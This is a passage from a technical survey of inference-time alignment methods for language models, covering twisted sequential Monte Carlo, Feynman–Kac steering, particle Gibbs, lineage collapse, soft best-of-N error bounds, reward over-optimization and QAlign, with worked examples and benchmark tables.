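The sampler is not given the values 1.9 and 6.4, so it has to estimate them. Earlier SMC work on language models relied on signals available within a few tokens. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trained a network to forecast the final reward. They call ψ a twist function because multiplying the reference model's probability by ψ(*x*) bends it toward the target. For a target proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\phi(y)$, where φ is any non-negative score of a finished text, they prove that the optimal twist is, up to a constant factor, the average of φ over the reference model's completions. With φ = exp(reward/λ), this average is the energy term, and its logarithm is the soft value function of reinforcement learning.

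Their training method, contrastive twist learning, tries to match the target at every length. Write $\sigma_t$ for the distribution of the first *t* tokens under the target and $\pi_t$ for the distribution that the current twist implies, proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\,\psi(x_t)$. Training minimizes the sum over *t* of $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma_t \,\|\, \pi_t)$. To do so, it adjusts the network's parameters along

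$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \sigma_t}[\nabla \log \psi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_t}[\nabla \log \psi(x)].$$

The first term raises the twist on partial texts drawn from the target, and the second lowers it on partial texts where its current value is too high. This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalizes low twist values on texts the target includes. Zhao and colleagues chose it so that errors early in a text would not lead the sampler to discard partial texts that have good completions.

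The first term is hard to estimate because it needs samples from the target, which the procedure is meant to produce. Rejection sampling can sometimes provide them. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues draw full texts with the current sampler and weight them by the true φ. If the current sampler never produces a good text, there are no good examples for training the twist.

A learned twist can also improve the proposal. For given twists, the proposal that makes the next weights as even as possible is the step rule with ψ in place of *E*. With exact twists, every particle in the two-opening example would have the same weight, 2.8, so resampling would be unnecessary. This proposal is practical for language models because a network can output the twist for every token in the vocabulary at once. However, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*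 (2025), which builds on this framework, notes that generating from such a proposal can take two forward passes, one for the language model and one for the twist.

### Trapping the normalizer between two bounds

To compare samplers, Zhao and colleagues needed to measure how far each one's output was from the target. An SMC run estimates the normalizer Z by averaging the incremental weights in each round and multiplying the averages together. The logarithm of this estimate is on average below log Z and, as with soft best-of-*N*, the average gap is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the sampler's output to the target.

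Zhao and colleagues added an upper bound, which requires one exact sample from the target. They put this sample in the population and guarantee that it survives every resampling, so the population contains the kind of text that an ordinary run might miss. They otherwise run SMC as usual. The logarithm of the resulting estimate is too high on average, and the excess bounds the KL divergence in the other direction.

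For ten finished answers in the two-opening example, the lower bound averages 0.938 and the upper bound 1.113, while the true log Z is 1.030. The gap of 0.175 is an upper limit on the sum of the two KL divergences between soft best-of-10 and its target. The actual sum is about 0.035, so the test is conservative. Unlike the bracket of Deng and colleagues, these bounds hold on average for any number of particles.

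The exact sample can be hard to obtain. Rejection sampling can provide one for some targets, but it takes a lot of computation. For infilling, where the model must write a passage that leads into a given ending, one can have the model write the whole text and then treat its ending as the given one, which makes the beginning an exact sample. For a general reward and a small λ, neither method may be available.

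### Small models, rare texts

The 2024 experiments used small models. In the hardest test, TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories, had to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" with text that a classifier rated more than 99 percent likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of attempts per story, and weighting finished texts from the reference model generally found none. SMC with learned twists eventually brought the two bounds together when the reference model was the proposal, and did so with orders of magnitude fewer particles when the proposal was built from the twists. Resampling made no difference with the second proposal, because the twists had already guided the choice of tokens.

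Zhao and colleagues then evaluated each proposal on three softer targets, using single texts drawn without resampling. The targets were toxic stories, one-star product reviews written by GPT-2 Medium, and 15-token passages that lead into a given 10-token ending. Each cell of the table gives the KL divergence from sampler to target, then from target to sampler.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
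|---|---|---|---|
| Twists, contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Twists, fitted to the recursion | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| Twists, telling target from reference texts (SIXO) | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
| Twists, predicting the outcome (FUDGE) | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| Trained model, DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
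| Trained model, PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

The last two rows are ordinary training methods that produce a new model, and twists do not clearly beat them. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, got closest to the toxic-story target in the first direction but did worse in the second, which suggests that it leaves out some texts that the target includes. Contrastive twists did best on reviews, and DPG (distributional policy gradient) did best at infilling, where exact training samples are plentiful. Twists have the added advantage that a sampler can make up for their errors by using more particles, whereas a single draw from a trained model keeps the model's errors.

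Later work has kept the twisted sequential Monte Carlo framework. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) applied it to text that must meet constraints. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extended it to discrete diffusion, using a small twist network that takes the main model's last hidden state as input and adds less than 5 percent to that model's running time. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) belongs to a later group of methods for reducing noise. All of these methods need training for each new reward, which guided decoding was supposed to avoid.

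### Guessing the finished text in one step

Masked diffusion models may make it possible to estimate the energy term of a partly masked text without training. The network predicts all the masked positions at every step, so the sampler can fill them in from those predictions, score the result and use the score as a forecast of the final reward. The sampler needs the same network run for its next step, so the only significant extra computation is the reward function. A more faithful estimate would require running the remaining diffusion steps, perhaps hundreds, for every completion.

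The estimate can be wrong because the network predicts each position separately. Suppose a calculation is finished except for two masked digits, and the model would end up writing 48, which is correct, or 57, which is wrong, with equal probability. With exp(1/λ) = 10, the energy term is 5.5. The network separately predicts 4 or 5 for the first digit and 8 or 7 for the second, all at 50 percent. Filling them independently gives 48 only a quarter of the time, so the estimate tends to 3.25. If the correct answer were 47, which the model would never write, the energy term would be 1, but the estimate would still tend to 3.25. Drawing more fillings does not help in either case, because they come from the wrong distribution.

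*Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) works out how such an error affects the sampler's choices. In its example, a three-letter text must be zero or more *a*'s followed by at least one *b*. The last letter is already *b*, and the sampler fills the middle position before the first.

- If the middle letter is *a*, the first must be *a* too. If it is *b*, either first letter is valid.
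- Before the middle letter is in place, the network gives *a* and *b* equal probability at the first position. The forecast is a 0.5 chance of a valid text after *a* and a certainty after *b*, so the sampler picks *a* with probability 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.
- Once the middle letter is *a*, the network revises its prediction and gives *a* a probability of 0.9 at the first position. The right probability for the middle *a* was therefore 0.9/1.9, or 9/19.

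The sampler never produces an invalid text, but it produces *aab* too rarely. Thimmaiah and colleagues use SMC to correct this, multiplying each particle's weight by the ratio of the new forecast to the old one. For the middle *a*, that ratio is 0.9/0.5, which turns odds of 1 to 2 into the correct 9 to 10. They can compute this ratio exactly because their rewards are yes-or-no format rules, for which a computer can add up all the independent fillings. For a general reward, the forecast is noisy as well as biased. The correction also requires enough particles, and a method that only keeps the candidate with the best one-step forecast does not make it.

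### Feynman–Kac steering

The one-step guess became widely known through Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*. Their method, Feynman–Kac steering, is SMC for diffusion models with a free choice of intermediate weights, which they call potentials. The only condition is that the potentials along a whole path multiply to exp(reward/λ). (Their λ is the 1/λ of the formulas here.)

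The difference potential is $\exp[(\rho(x_t) - \rho(x_{t-1}))/\lambda]$, where ρ(*x*) is the forecast reward of a partial text. This is the incremental weight above with ψ = exp(ρ/λ). It favors particles whose forecast improves, so a particle that reaches the highest possible reward early can gain no more weight from it. The max potential uses the best forecast so far, and the sum potential uses the total of all forecasts so far. Both need a final potential that divides out the earlier ones. In tests on image models, the max potential gave the best average results but could leave the particles less varied. With four particles, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.616 for prompt following with the max potential, 0.578 with the difference potential and 0.569 with the sum potential.

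For text, Singhal and colleagues used the difference potential and resampled 50 times per run. The table gives their results for MDLM, a masked diffusion model with 170 million parameters, on 50-token continuations. The first column lists the reward used to steer the sampler.

| Reward | Measure | Unsteered | Best-of-4 | Steering, 4 particles | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | Perplexity (lower is better) | 85.3 | 55.5 | 49.0 | 46.9 |
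| Three-word statistics | Perplexity (lower is better) | 85.3 | 52.1 | 40.3 | 45.9 |
| Grammar classifier | Percent acceptable | 28.9 | 59.4 | 69.8 | 73.1 |
| Toxicity classifier | Percent toxic | 0.3 | 2.2 | 23.0 | 3.7 |

When good texts are fairly common, steering four particles works about as well as taking four to eight independent draws, or slightly more. Matching it takes far more draws when good texts are rare. The five-problem calculation suggests this pattern, since SMC saves the most when finished texts almost never have high weight.

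Better forecasts also helped. The toxicity row uses several random fillings per particle instead of one guess. With eight particles, using the larger number of fillings instead of the smaller raised the toxic share from 53.4 to 64.7 percent. When measured by a second classifier not used for steering, the share rose only from 48.3 to 51.7 percent, so much of the improvement was specific to the classifier used as the reward.

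### Revising whole trajectories

An SMC run passes through the text once, so it can't recover a good beginning that it drops. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (Dang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses particle Gibbs sampling, which runs several passes and carries one result from each pass into the next. A trajectory here is the full sequence of partly masked texts that leads from all masks to a finished answer.

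1. Generate one trajectory with the reference model and call it the reference trajectory.
2. Start *k* particles from the fully masked text. One of them retraces the reference trajectory, and the other *k* − 1 take new random steps.
3. After each step, weight all *k* particles and resample the *k* − 1 free ones. A free particle can become a copy of the reference particle and branch off from it, but the reference particle itself always survives.
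4. At the end, draw one of the *k* trajectories according to its final weight. This becomes the reference trajectory for the next pass.

Dang and colleagues define the partial reward of *x* as λ log *E*(*x*), so the weight for a step is the ratio of two energy terms. Singhal and colleagues instead average exp(reward) over the fillings and apply 1/λ afterward, which gives less credit to a partial text with one excellent filling among several poor ones.

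The convergence theorem, adapted from the statistical literature, applies to any *k* of at least 2. It shows that the output approaches the tilted distribution as the number of passes grows, provided that the partial rewards are exact, which requires unlimited completions. Dang and colleagues instead estimate them from one-step guesses. This alone need not bias the result, since the intermediate estimates cancel. A bigger problem is that the algorithm as printed counts the reward twice. It resamples finished texts by a weight that already includes their reward, then draws the new reference trajectory in proportion to exp(reward/λ) again. With many particles, a sampler that followed these steps exactly would answer the two-opening problem correctly 96 percent of the time instead of the target's 71. The resulting distribution is the one for half the intended λ, which may be welcome when the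 reward is reliable.

The main test was GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, with LLaDA-8B-Instruct as the reference model. A process reward model scored the text after each 32-token block, so this experiment used no completions or one-step guesses. Dang and colleagues compared methods using the same total number of particles, counting two passes of eight as 16. With 16 particles, SMC solved 92.3 percent of the problems and particle Gibbs solved 93.3 percent. Across particle budgets, extra passes raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points.

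An adaptive version did better by starting from the model's single most confident answer and running further passes only if the reward was below a threshold. It reached 90.1 percent with an average of 2.9 particles, while SMC reached 88.6 percent with four. With an average of 24.8 particles, the adaptive version reached 94.5 percent. Stopping early on easy problems would help any sampler, but Dang and colleagues did not give SMC that option, so the fixed version is the fairer measure of what revision contributes. Passes also have to run one after another, while particles can run in parallel, so equal particle counts do not mean equal waiting time.

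On short texts, Dang and colleagues split fixed particle budgets across different numbers of passes. With a reward for toxicity and 16 particles in total, one pass of 16 produced 81.3 percent toxic texts, while eight passes of two produced only 15.7 percent. With 64 particles, every split produced between 96 and 98 percent. More passes help once each has enough particles to find something new. More computation did not always help. On the grammar reward, the share of acceptable texts from a single pass fell from 89.7 percent with 32 particles to 78.7 percent with 256, and they do not explain the drop.

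They also reran Feynman–Kac steering and best-of-*N* on MDLM. For grammar, best-of-*N* did better, the reverse of what Singhal and colleagues had found. Best-of-4 produced acceptable text 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 48.4 percent for steering by random one-step fillings. With 16 particles, the rates were 96.9 and 76.2 percent. Filling each mask with a likely token instead of a random one raised steering to 66.6 percent with 4 particles and 94.8 percent with 16. Such fillings are biased but much less noisy, and using one per particle gave the best results for the computation used. So for a common attribute, noise in the reward estimates can outweigh the benefit of early selection. On toxicity, best-of-*N* remained far behind steering, at 11.4 percent with 16 draws.

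### When all survivors share one ancestor

Resampling copies some particles and deletes others, and a deleted lineage never comes back. After enough rounds, all *N* particles may descend from a single early partial text. This is called particle collapse, particle impoverishment, or lineage collapse. There are still *N* particles, but they all begin with the same text, including any mistakes in it.

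Resampling loses some particles purely by chance. Ordinary (multinomial) resampling of 16 equally weighted particles makes 16 independent draws, and each particle has a probability of $(1 - 1/16)^{16}$, about 0.36, of never being drawn. On average, only 10.3 of the 16 particles survive one round.

Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keep the Lineages Alive* that the usual warning signal, the effective sample size, cannot detect this. It depends only on the weights, and multinomial resampling makes all the weights equal, so it is 16 out of 16 right after a third of the lines have been lost. In a diffusion sampler that uses the model's own confidence as its reward, they found that 5.2 of 16 lines reached the end on GSM8K with LLaDA-1.5, and 1.1 with Dream-7B. Dang and colleagues report that the effective sample size in particle Gibbs rises toward its maximum over successive passes,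 from 5.6 to 7.8 out of 8 in one setting, and take this as a sign of convergence. This evidence is weakened by the same problem, because eight near-copies of one text would also have nearly equal weights.

Unreliable early estimates of future reward make collapse worse. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared a process reward model's scores for the first 1,000 tokens of a solution with the measured probability that the solution would be correct. The scores were consistently too high. They also differed too much between particles before it was possible to tell which would succeed, so the sampler narrowed to a few of them early.

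The simplest remedy is to resample less often. Many samplers carry their weights forward and resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, often half of *N*. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) explains that resampling makes the population less diverse but more representative of the target. Singhal and colleagues resample at fixed intervals for similar reasons.

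Another remedy, systematic resampling, makes the draw less random by replacing the *N* independent draws with *N* evenly spaced pointers that share one random offset. A particle with an expected 2.3 copies then gets two or three, and if all weights are equal, every particle survives. But *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) explains that a low-weight particle with an expected 0.3 copies still disappears 70 percent of the time, even if it would have led to a correct answer.

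Giannone and colleagues combine systematic resampling with a temperature. During the first half of generation, whenever the effective sample size drops to half of *N* or less, they flatten the weights, and they flatten them more the lower it has dropped. On 128 problems from the MATH500 benchmark, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.2 to 66.4 percent. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 70.3 to 71.1 percent, a difference of one problem. Optionally, the method extends each particle by one step, uses the extension's score to adjust the particle's weight, and then discards the extension. This extension is a very short completion and requires one more generation step per particle.

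Ahmadi and colleagues question whether resampling has to equalize the weights. They use an existing scheme called Chopthin, which splits heavy particles into several lighter ones, removes some of the very light ones at random and leaves the rest unchanged, with unequal weights. The largest weight it returns is at most 5.8 times the smallest, which keeps the effective sample size at *N*/2 or above. Before resampling, they also raise any weight below 1/*N* of the largest to that level, so that one bad early score doesn't necessarily eliminate a particle. Raising these weights changes the target slightly, in favor of low-reward texts.

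With both changes, the number of surviving lines on GSM8K with LLaDA-1.5 rose from 5.2 to 10.0. The share of problems with at least one correct particle rose in all twelve combinations of model, reward and benchmark, by 1.8 to 25.6 points. Accuracy after a reward model picked the final answer rose in eleven of the twelve, by at most 7.9 points with LLaDA-1.5 and 18.3 with Dream-7B. *D5P4* (2026) reports that rewarding diversity during selection delays collapse in diffusion decoding but does not prevent it at extreme settings. To address this, it adds a hard constraint that makes the sampler select from separate groups of candidates.

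## 2025: how many whole answers are needed, and what a flawed reward does

SMC selects among partial texts, so it needs an estimate of the energy term for each one. Soft best-of-N avoids this by weighting only finished answers. Its output can still be poor if N is too small for the output to follow the tilted distribution, or if the reward is flawed and the tilted distribution itself favors bad answers. Drawing more answers reduces the sampling error but can worsen the damage from a flawed reward.

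### How close N answers get to the target

Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, derived a bound on the sampling error. Write $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ for the weight of an answer, Z for the average weight under the reference model, and $p_N$ for the output distribution of soft best-of-N. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_N) \le \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{Z^2}\right).$$

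The fraction Var(w)/Z² is the relative variance of the weights. The proof starts from the probability that the sampler returns a particular answer $y$. Since all N draws are interchangeable, this is

$$p_N(y) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, w(y)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N}{w(y) + w(y_2) + \dots + w(y_N)}\right].$$

The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average. Replacing each of the other N − 1 weights by Z therefore gives a lower limit on $p_N(y)$, and

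$$\frac{p^*(y)}{p_N(y)} \le \frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{w(y)}{N Z}.$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the left side, averaged over answers drawn from the target. Moving the average inside the logarithm cannot decrease the result, and the target's average of w/Z is 1 plus the relative variance. Substituting this gives the bound.

In the two-opening example, the variance of the weights is 12.96 and Z² is 7.84, so the relative variance is about 1.65. For N = 10, the bound is log 1.165, or about 0.15 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), while the exact divergence is 0.017. Verdun and colleagues argue that the 1/N rate cannot be improved, but they omit a term of order 1/N from their supporting calculation, which is for a yes-or-no reward like this one. In this example, the exact divergence falls roughly as 1/N², to about 0.0001 at N = 100.

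The bound worsens quickly as the number of parts in an answer grows. For one problem, 16 answers guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats. For the five-problem prompt from the previous section, the relative variance is 2.65⁵ − 1, or about 130, and the same guarantee requires about 1,240 answers.

### The price of a rare success

Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and the reference model succeeds with probability q. With $c = e^{1/\lambda}$, the relative variance is

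$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{Z^2} = \frac{q(1-q)(c-1)^2}{(1 + q(c-1))^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1-q}{q} \quad \text{as } \lambda \to 0.$$

For a success rate of one in a thousand, the limit is 999. Guaranteeing 0.1 nats then takes about 9,500 answers according to the bound, while the exact requirement is about 2,350. Both are small multiples of 1/q. This agrees with a general rule from Chatterjee and Diaconis, which *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) cites, that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the proposal. A target that contains only successes has a divergence of log(1/q), so it needs about 1/q samples.

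Rare successes require many answers only when λ is small. With c = 10 and the same one-in-a-thousand success rate, the relative variance is 0.08, because successes make up only 1 percent of the tilted distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues show that λ ≥ 1/log(1 + 4Nε) is enough to keep the divergence below ε. With ε = 0.1, the smallest λ that meets this condition is 0.62 for 10 answers and 0.17 for 1,000, so a hundred times as many answers lowers the minimum by less than a factor of four.

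### When the reward is wrong

A small change to the two-opening example shows what a flawed reward can do. Suppose 1 percent of answers are wrong but get a reward of 2, 20 percent are correct and get 1, and the remaining 79 percent are wrong and get 0. The table gives the share of correct outputs.

| Method | N = 10 | N very large |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N, exp(1/λ) = 10 | 58% | 53% |
| Soft best-of-N, exp(1/λ) = 100 | 78% | 17% |
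| Best-of-N | 81% | 0% |

With ten answers, the most aggressive method is the most accurate, because nine batches in ten contain no misleading answer. With very many answers, the order reverses. Best-of-N peaks at 83 percent with 14 answers and falls to 37 percent with 100. Soft best-of-N with the smaller λ also gets worse, because it was accurate at N = 10 only because it had not yet reached its target. Only the limit in the right-hand column depends on the reward and λ but not on N.

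*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. Researchers use the terms "reward over-optimization" and "reward hacking" for the resulting fall in true quality.

### Coverage and a pessimistic remedy

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how much true quality any sampler can guarantee with an imperfect reward. They measure the flaw by ε², the average squared difference between the available and the true reward over the reference model's answers. The other quantity that matters is coverage. For a distribution π of good answers that one would like to match, it is

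$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

A small C means the reference model already produces such answers fairly often. If π contains only the reference model's correct answers, in their original proportions, C is 1/q, or 5 in the original two-opening example. For the tilted distribution, C equals 1 plus the relative variance, so the same quantity determines both the sampling error and the exposure to a flawed reward.

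Huang and colleagues prove that no method based only on sampling and scoring can guarantee an average true reward closer to π's than about √C·ε, however many answers it draws. Best-of-N can do worse. For rewards of at most 1, they bound its shortfall, up to constant factors, by

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The left term shrinks as the batch becomes more likely to contain a good answer. The right term grows because best-of-N can multiply the probability of any answer by as much as N. If the reward's errors are concentrated on the answers best-of-N selects, the average squared error rises from ε² to as much as Nε², an error of √N·ε. Even the best N can leave a shortfall of order ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large as ε.

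Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, changes the penalty for leaving the reference model. In place of the KL divergence it uses the chi-squared divergence, half the average of (p/p_ref − 1)² under the reference model, multiplied by a constant β. The optimum becomes

$$p(y) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \max\left(0, \frac{r(y) - \nu}{\beta}\right),$$

where ν makes the probabilities sum to one. Weights now grow in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. In the flawed example, the best choice of β (0.22, with ν = 0) yields 91 percent correct answers, whereas no value of λ gets the tilted distribution above 53 percent. To sample from this distribution, the algorithm draws N answers, solves for ν from their scores, and then goes through answers one at a time, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight.

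With β near ε/√C and enough samples, the shortfall is of order √C·ε, which matches the lower limit for any method. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds as N grows, though accuracy can decline if it starts above the guaranteed level. The tilted distribution has no such guarantee at any λ. In practice C and ε are unknown, so β still needs tuning.

On GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism had its largest measured advantage over best-of-N with the weakest reward model. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-N on 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini for each problem. With OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N was 5.6 percent less accurate than a single answer, while InferenceTimePessimism was 0.9 percent more accurate. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1 percent and InferenceTimePessimism 12.4 percent. On the harder MATH benchmark, however, InferenceTimePessimism had its largest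 lead with the 7-billion-parameter model, gaining 26.7 percent against 21.7 for best-of-N. The setup favored InferenceTimePessimism, which used its best β while best-of-N used a fixed and very large N. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error.

The choice of metric also matters. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) compared methods by win rate, or how often one method's answer beats another's, rather than by average true reward. They proved that earlier alternatives to best-of-N are suboptimal by this measure and proposed a variant of best-of-N that avoids reward hacking.

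### QAlign: rewriting one answer many times

Faria and Smith sample from the tilted distribution by revising an answer repeatedly. They considered plain importance sampling but objected that nothing steers its independent answers toward high reward. If good answers are rare, most of the computation goes into answers with almost no weight. Their method, QAlign, uses each answer as the starting point for the next:

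1. Choose a position in the current answer $y$ uniformly at random.
2. Keep everything before that position and let the reference model write a new ending, which gives a proposed answer $y'$.
3. Score $y'$ and accept it with the probability below. If it is rejected, keep $y$ and count it again.

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \exp\left(\frac{r(y') - r(y)}{\lambda}\right) \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}.$$

Here |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. The formula is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which makes a chain of random proposals settle into a chosen distribution. The general rule accepts with probability

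$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p^*(y')\, q(y \mid y')}{p^*(y)\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\},$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. The normalizer Z cancels in the ratio. So do the reference model's probabilities, because the model that defines the target also writes the new endings. What remains is the difference in reward and the ratio of lengths, which arises because a position in a longer answer is less likely to be chosen. QAlign therefore needs no access to the model's probabilities, and it could run on a closed model that accepts a partial answer and continues it.

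The rule reaches the right target in the two-opening example. Suppose all answers have the same length and every proposal rewrites the whole answer. A correct answer turns into a wrong one with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 per step, since the proposal is wrong 80 percent of the time and the rule accepts a drop in reward one time in ten. A wrong answer turns into a correct one with probability 0.2. These two changes are equally frequent when the chain spends 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, of its time on correct answers, which matches the tilted probability.

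Real chains approach the target more slowly. Successive answers share their beginnings, so they provide less information than the same number of independent answers, and the steps must run one after another. QAlign returns the most common final answer in the chain or, for open-ended tasks, the answer whose wording overlaps most with the others.

Faria and Smith first used a reward model trained specifically for mathematics, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference model and up to 4,096 answers per problem. On GSM8K, best-of-N was ahead of QAlign for a while, then got worse. Majority voting, which ignores the reward, soon leveled off, while QAlign kept improving. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, and QAlign needed a lot of computation to match majority voting.

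They then tested a general-purpose reward model with Tülu3-8B-SFT, and best-of-N reached its turning point earlier than with the specialized one. The table gives accuracy in percent with 1,024 answers. Weighted voting is majority voting with importance weights, and the last column shows majority voting with a version of the model that its developers had trained further on human preferences.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Weighted voting | QAlign | Majority voting, preference-trained model |
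|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Best-of-N did worse on average than ignoring the reward altogether, but it also returns a single answer while the other methods combine many, so the reward is not the only difference. The fairest comparison for QAlign is with weighted voting, which in principle targets the same tilted distribution. QAlign's 7.9-point lead suggests that 1,024 independent answers were too few for weighted voting. But QAlign's chain may not have reached the target distribution either, and may have benefited from staying close to the reference model. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell which explanation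 is right.

### How often more answers hurt

Two studies from 2026 differ on how common over-optimization is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST, the reward model that had done badly for Huang and colleagues. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then used its prediction error on each new answer as the penalty. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

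| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three benchmarks, even though the network was trained only on GSM8K answers. On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward worked best, so using the OASST reward made results worse at every weight Yu and colleagues tried. They consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative because it penalizes all departures from the reference model alike, including those toward better answers. Their penalty applies to each answer separately, so a sampler could subtract it from the reward before computing exp(reward/λ).

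Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found far fewer failures. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The top eighth of answers by score were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. Results with one reward model peaked at N = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others made the output worse as soon as N exceeded 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. The largest of these three models had 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

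The budgets help explain the disagreement. Best-of-32 rarely looks beyond the top few percent of scores, while best-of-512 depends mostly on the top fraction of a percent. Gui and colleagues warn that no test with a limited pool of answers can rule out a decline at larger N. They also show how the outcome depends on the distribution of the reward's errors, assuming that true quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it:

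- With normally distributed errors, drawing more answers keeps helping.
- With Laplace errors, whose extremes are more common, the benefit levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more common still, quality eventually returns to that of a single random answer.

If the errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, even normally distributed errors can push best-of-N below a single random answer.

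### What λ can and cannot protect against

The reward temperature λ limits how far a flawed reward can shift the target distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, tilting multiplies the probability of any answer by at most exp(1/λ), however many answers the sampler draws. If exp(1/λ) is 10 and one answer in a thousand wrongly gets a high reward, such answers make up at most 1 percent of the tilted distribution. Best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by up to N, so its limit loosens as N grows. Faria and Smith derive an approximate conversion between the two methods for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. By their formula, best-of-16 behaves like a tilted distribution with λ = 0.62σ, and best-of-1,024 like one with λ = 0.32σ.

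This protection is weak against common flaws. If one answer in ten wrongly gets a high reward and all the others score 0, the same λ raises the share of these misleading answers from 10 to 53 percent. The KL penalty depends only on the distance from the reference model, so it penalizes moving toward a bad answer as much as moving toward an equally likely good one.

Choosing λ well requires some knowledge of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune finds the best λ or N from a set of answers scored with both the available reward and the true reward. Faria and Smith set λ so that the chain accepted about half its proposals on 128 GSM8K training problems, which makes the chain move well but does not measure how far to trust the reward. The best setting may also differ between uses. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports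 that soft best-of-75 gave modest protection in robot control, but no single λ was best for both of its measures under every type of error. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adapt the strength of the penalty to how often extreme rewards occur, with more caution when they are common.

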